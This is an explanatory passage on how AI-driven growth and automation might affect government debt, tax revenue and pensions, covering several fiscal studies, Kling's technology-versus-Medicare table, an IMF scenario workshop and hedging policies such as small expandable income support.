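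In April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues found only limited evidence in real interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon. If investors are well informed, this is some evidence that such growth is not coming soon. But those rates predate the autumn's mathematical results and the forecasts of shorter AI timelines that followed.

A government could benefit from borrowing at fixed rates for long periods if investors are underestimating AI. Suppose it had borrowed at 2.5% and growth then jumped to 10%. Its debt would fall from 100% of GDP to about 96% in the first year, even if new borrowers had to pay 12%. The advantage would shrink as old bonds matured and the government replaced them at higher rates.

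### How income moves out of the tax base

The arithmetic above holds the deficit constant, but AI could change the deficit too. Individual income taxes supply 52% of US federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6%, according to another Fortune article (2026). Most people's taxable income comes from wages, which governments generally tax more heavily than profits and capital gains.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60% of income. Revenue is then 21% of GDP. If workers' share falls to zero, as it nearly does under full automation, revenue drops to 15%, and a deficit of 3% of GDP before interest payments becomes 9%. With 10% growth and 5% interest, debt then rises from 100% to 104.5% of GDP in a year, whereas it would have fallen with the 3% deficit.

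Dynan and colleagues find a similar effect with much milder assumptions. They estimate US debt after 30 years if AI makes productivity grow faster than the Congressional Budget Office expects and Congress doesn't change policy.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
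| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital alone | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 81% |

Greater inequality reduces the debt in the third row because richer people pay higher tax rates. But doubling the productivity gain doesn't reduce the debt any further if all the income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes capital income at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the richest fifth's income in general.

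Even the 39-point improvement in the second row may be partly unrealistic. About 30 points of it come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, new retirees' pensions rise with wages, but existing retirees' pensions rise only with prices, so the elderly fall behind workers. Over several decades, Congress has kept most other categories of spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, much of the saving would disappear.

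Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% within a decade. More than half of this gain could be lost if people live longer and draw pensions for more years, income shifts to capital, more people need support, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race raises military spending. Third Way reports similar results from the Budget Lab at Yale, whose estimate of the improvement falls from 1.6% of GDP to 0.8% after accounting for disruption to jobs. The Budget Lab's director, Martha Gimbel, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". Rogoff (2026), a former chief economist of the IMF, thinks AI is more likely to worsen deficits before it improves them, because governments facing widespread disruption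 will have priorities other than prudence.

These studies assume that extra output creates income that governments know how to tax. A Brookings article describes a scenario in which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly all the surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little taxable profit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that people might also get many of AI's benefits free or almost free, which would make them better off without creating income that the government could tax to fund pensions.

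### Kling's table with three scenarios

In 2003, the economist Arnold Kling described US fiscal policy as a race between technology and Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. He used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to represent technology. Econlib (2010) reprints his table of the possible results:

| | Technology fails | Technology succeeds |
|---|---|---|
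| The government reforms Medicare | Low Gear | Capitalist Utopia |
| The government doesn't reform it | Economic Implosion | Affordable Welfare State |

Kling (2003) explained on Econlib that in the Economic Implosion scenario, taxes become so high that productive people go abroad or work illegally. The government then has to raise taxes on everyone else, which drives more of them away. In the Affordable Welfare State scenario, technology creates enough wealth to pay for everything. Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, thought the country could then repay its debt as easily as a lottery winner pays off a car loan, but like Sumner, he wasn't comfortable relying on that outcome.

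He wrote that the economy would have won the race if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, but it has less than doubled.

The names suggest that Kling preferred reform in both columns. On that view, the government should reform whatever happens to technology and doesn't need a rule for deciding under uncertainty. The choice is difficult only if unnecessary reform does real harm, and people who lost health care or pensions that their country could easily have afforded might say it does.

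The table below includes this cost and adds pensions to health care. It replaces Kling's two columns with Sumner's scenarios and splits superintelligence into a good and a bad outcome. The scores are invented for illustration and measure how well people live, out of 100. Regret is the gap between a choice's score and the best score available in the same scenario.

| Choice | Slowdown | Human-level robots | Superintelligence with abundance | Superintelligence with extinction | Largest regret |
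|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reform now | 50 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Small reform, expanded if needed | 42 | 86 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| No reform | 20 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The **highest expected value** rule picks the policy with the best average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An optimist might give the slowdown 5%, the robots 65%, abundance 20% and extinction 10%. Full reform then averages 74.5, small reform 78 and no reform 79.5, so she doesn't reform. Someone who gives the slowdown 55%, the robots 30%, abundance 10% and extinction 5% chooses full reform, which averages 61.5, against 58.9 for small reform and 48 for none. With these scores, no reform beats small reform only if the robots are at least five and a half times as likely as the slowdown.

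**Avoiding the worst outcome.** Extinction scores zero whatever the government does about pensions, so a planner can't use this rule to choose between policies unless they leave extinction out. The slowdown is then the worst outcome, and full reform does best in it, so the rule favors full reform however unlikely the slowdown is.

Small reform has the least regret because it is never more than eight points behind the best choice. This result assumes that the government expands the reform in time. If delay reduced small reform's score in the slowdown to below 40, full reform would have the least regret instead. By 2010, Kling had lost confidence that politicians would manage even to muddle through.

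The superintelligence columns don't affect the ranking by expected value or regret, because every choice has the same score within each column. Sumner likewise saw little reason to worry about debt in either case. Debt policy still matters, though, because even someone who is 90% sure of superintelligence has to choose a policy for the other 10%, and only the relative chances of the slowdown and the robots should affect that choice. The one exception, which the table leaves out, is the cost of reform in the years before superintelligence arrives, which would count slightly in favour of waiting.

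### The IMF's scenario exercise

The IMF held a two-day workshop in December 2025 to work through similar choices. Barhoumi and colleagues report that about 30 staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups on the second day. The groups first discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments might respond.

Both of the IMF's scenarios assumed that AI and robots would be able to do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s. They differed in how quickly people adopted the technology:

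- In baseline diffusion, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. Investors lose confidence in 2027, which hurts companies that borrowed to build data centres.
- In runaway diffusion, companies adopt AI quickly with little regulation, robots build more robots, and a few large AI firms become extremely powerful.

AI keeps improving in both scenarios, but the same technology could leave a government with two very different budgets. Participants expected falling wage income to reduce tax revenue while more people needed support, especially in runaway diffusion. Countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad would suffer most, because the profits would be earned elsewhere. Existing debts would also limit spending when governments needed it most.

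The participants' main advice on tax was to collect more from unusually high profits without discouraging ordinary investment, to strengthen taxes on individuals' capital income, and to avoid crude taxes on robots. They wanted benefits that don't depend on having had a job. They also recommended that central banks use scenarios more, because AI would make inflation harder to interpret, and that regulators watch for excessive borrowing to finance AI. These conclusions come from group discussions and include no estimates of what each policy would cost or achieve.

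### Policies for all three scenarios

Korinek recommends diversifying policy across the scenarios, like an investment portfolio. He suggests starting new programmes, such as a basic income, small and expanding them when necessary. Paying each of the roughly 270 million US adults $1,000 a month would cost about 10% of GDP, which would require enormous tax rises in a slowdown. Paying them $50 a month would cost about 0.5%, and if wages collapsed, the government would already have everyone's bank details.

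| Policy | Slowdown | Human-level robots | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the deficit gradually | Lowers the risk of a debt crisis | Leaves room to borrow during the transition | Matters little |
| Tax capital income more consistently | Raises some revenue | Replaces lost taxes on wages | Spreads the wealth, if the government can still collect taxes |
| Start small income support that can grow | Costs little | Expands as wages fall | Expands, if the government still has resources |
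| Borrow for longer at fixed rates | Probably costs a little more | Saves a lot if rates rise | Saves a lot if rates rise and the debt still matters |
| Pay a large basic income now | Requires very high taxes | Replaces wages | Replaces wages, if the money is there |
| Rely on growth to pay the debt | Risks a debt crisis | Works if tax revenue keeps up and interest rates stay low | Matters little |
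| Retrain people for particular jobs | Helps if employers need the skills | The jobs may disappear | The jobs may disappear |

The first three policies are worthwhile in every scenario where fiscal policy matters. The fourth is like insurance, since the government would pay a small premium in a slowdown to avoid a large bill if rates rose. The last three are bets, because a large basic income and reliance on growth both assume that machines will soon produce enormous wealth, and retraining assumes that machines won't also take the new jobs.

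Governments could start taxing capital more consistently by closing existing gaps. US investors can postpone tax on a gain until they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues estimate that these rules reduce the effective rate on capital gains for the richest fifth to about 9%. Closing the gaps would raise revenue even if AI progress fell short of expectations, though some investors would save less or move their money abroad.

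A small programme is a good hedge only if someone expands it in time. The law could expand it automatically, for example by raising payments whenever workers' share of national income fell below a set level. GDP growth would be a poor trigger, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation it gives almost no warning of full automation. The law would also need to raise taxes on capital, since payments would otherwise grow just as falling wages reduced income tax revenue.
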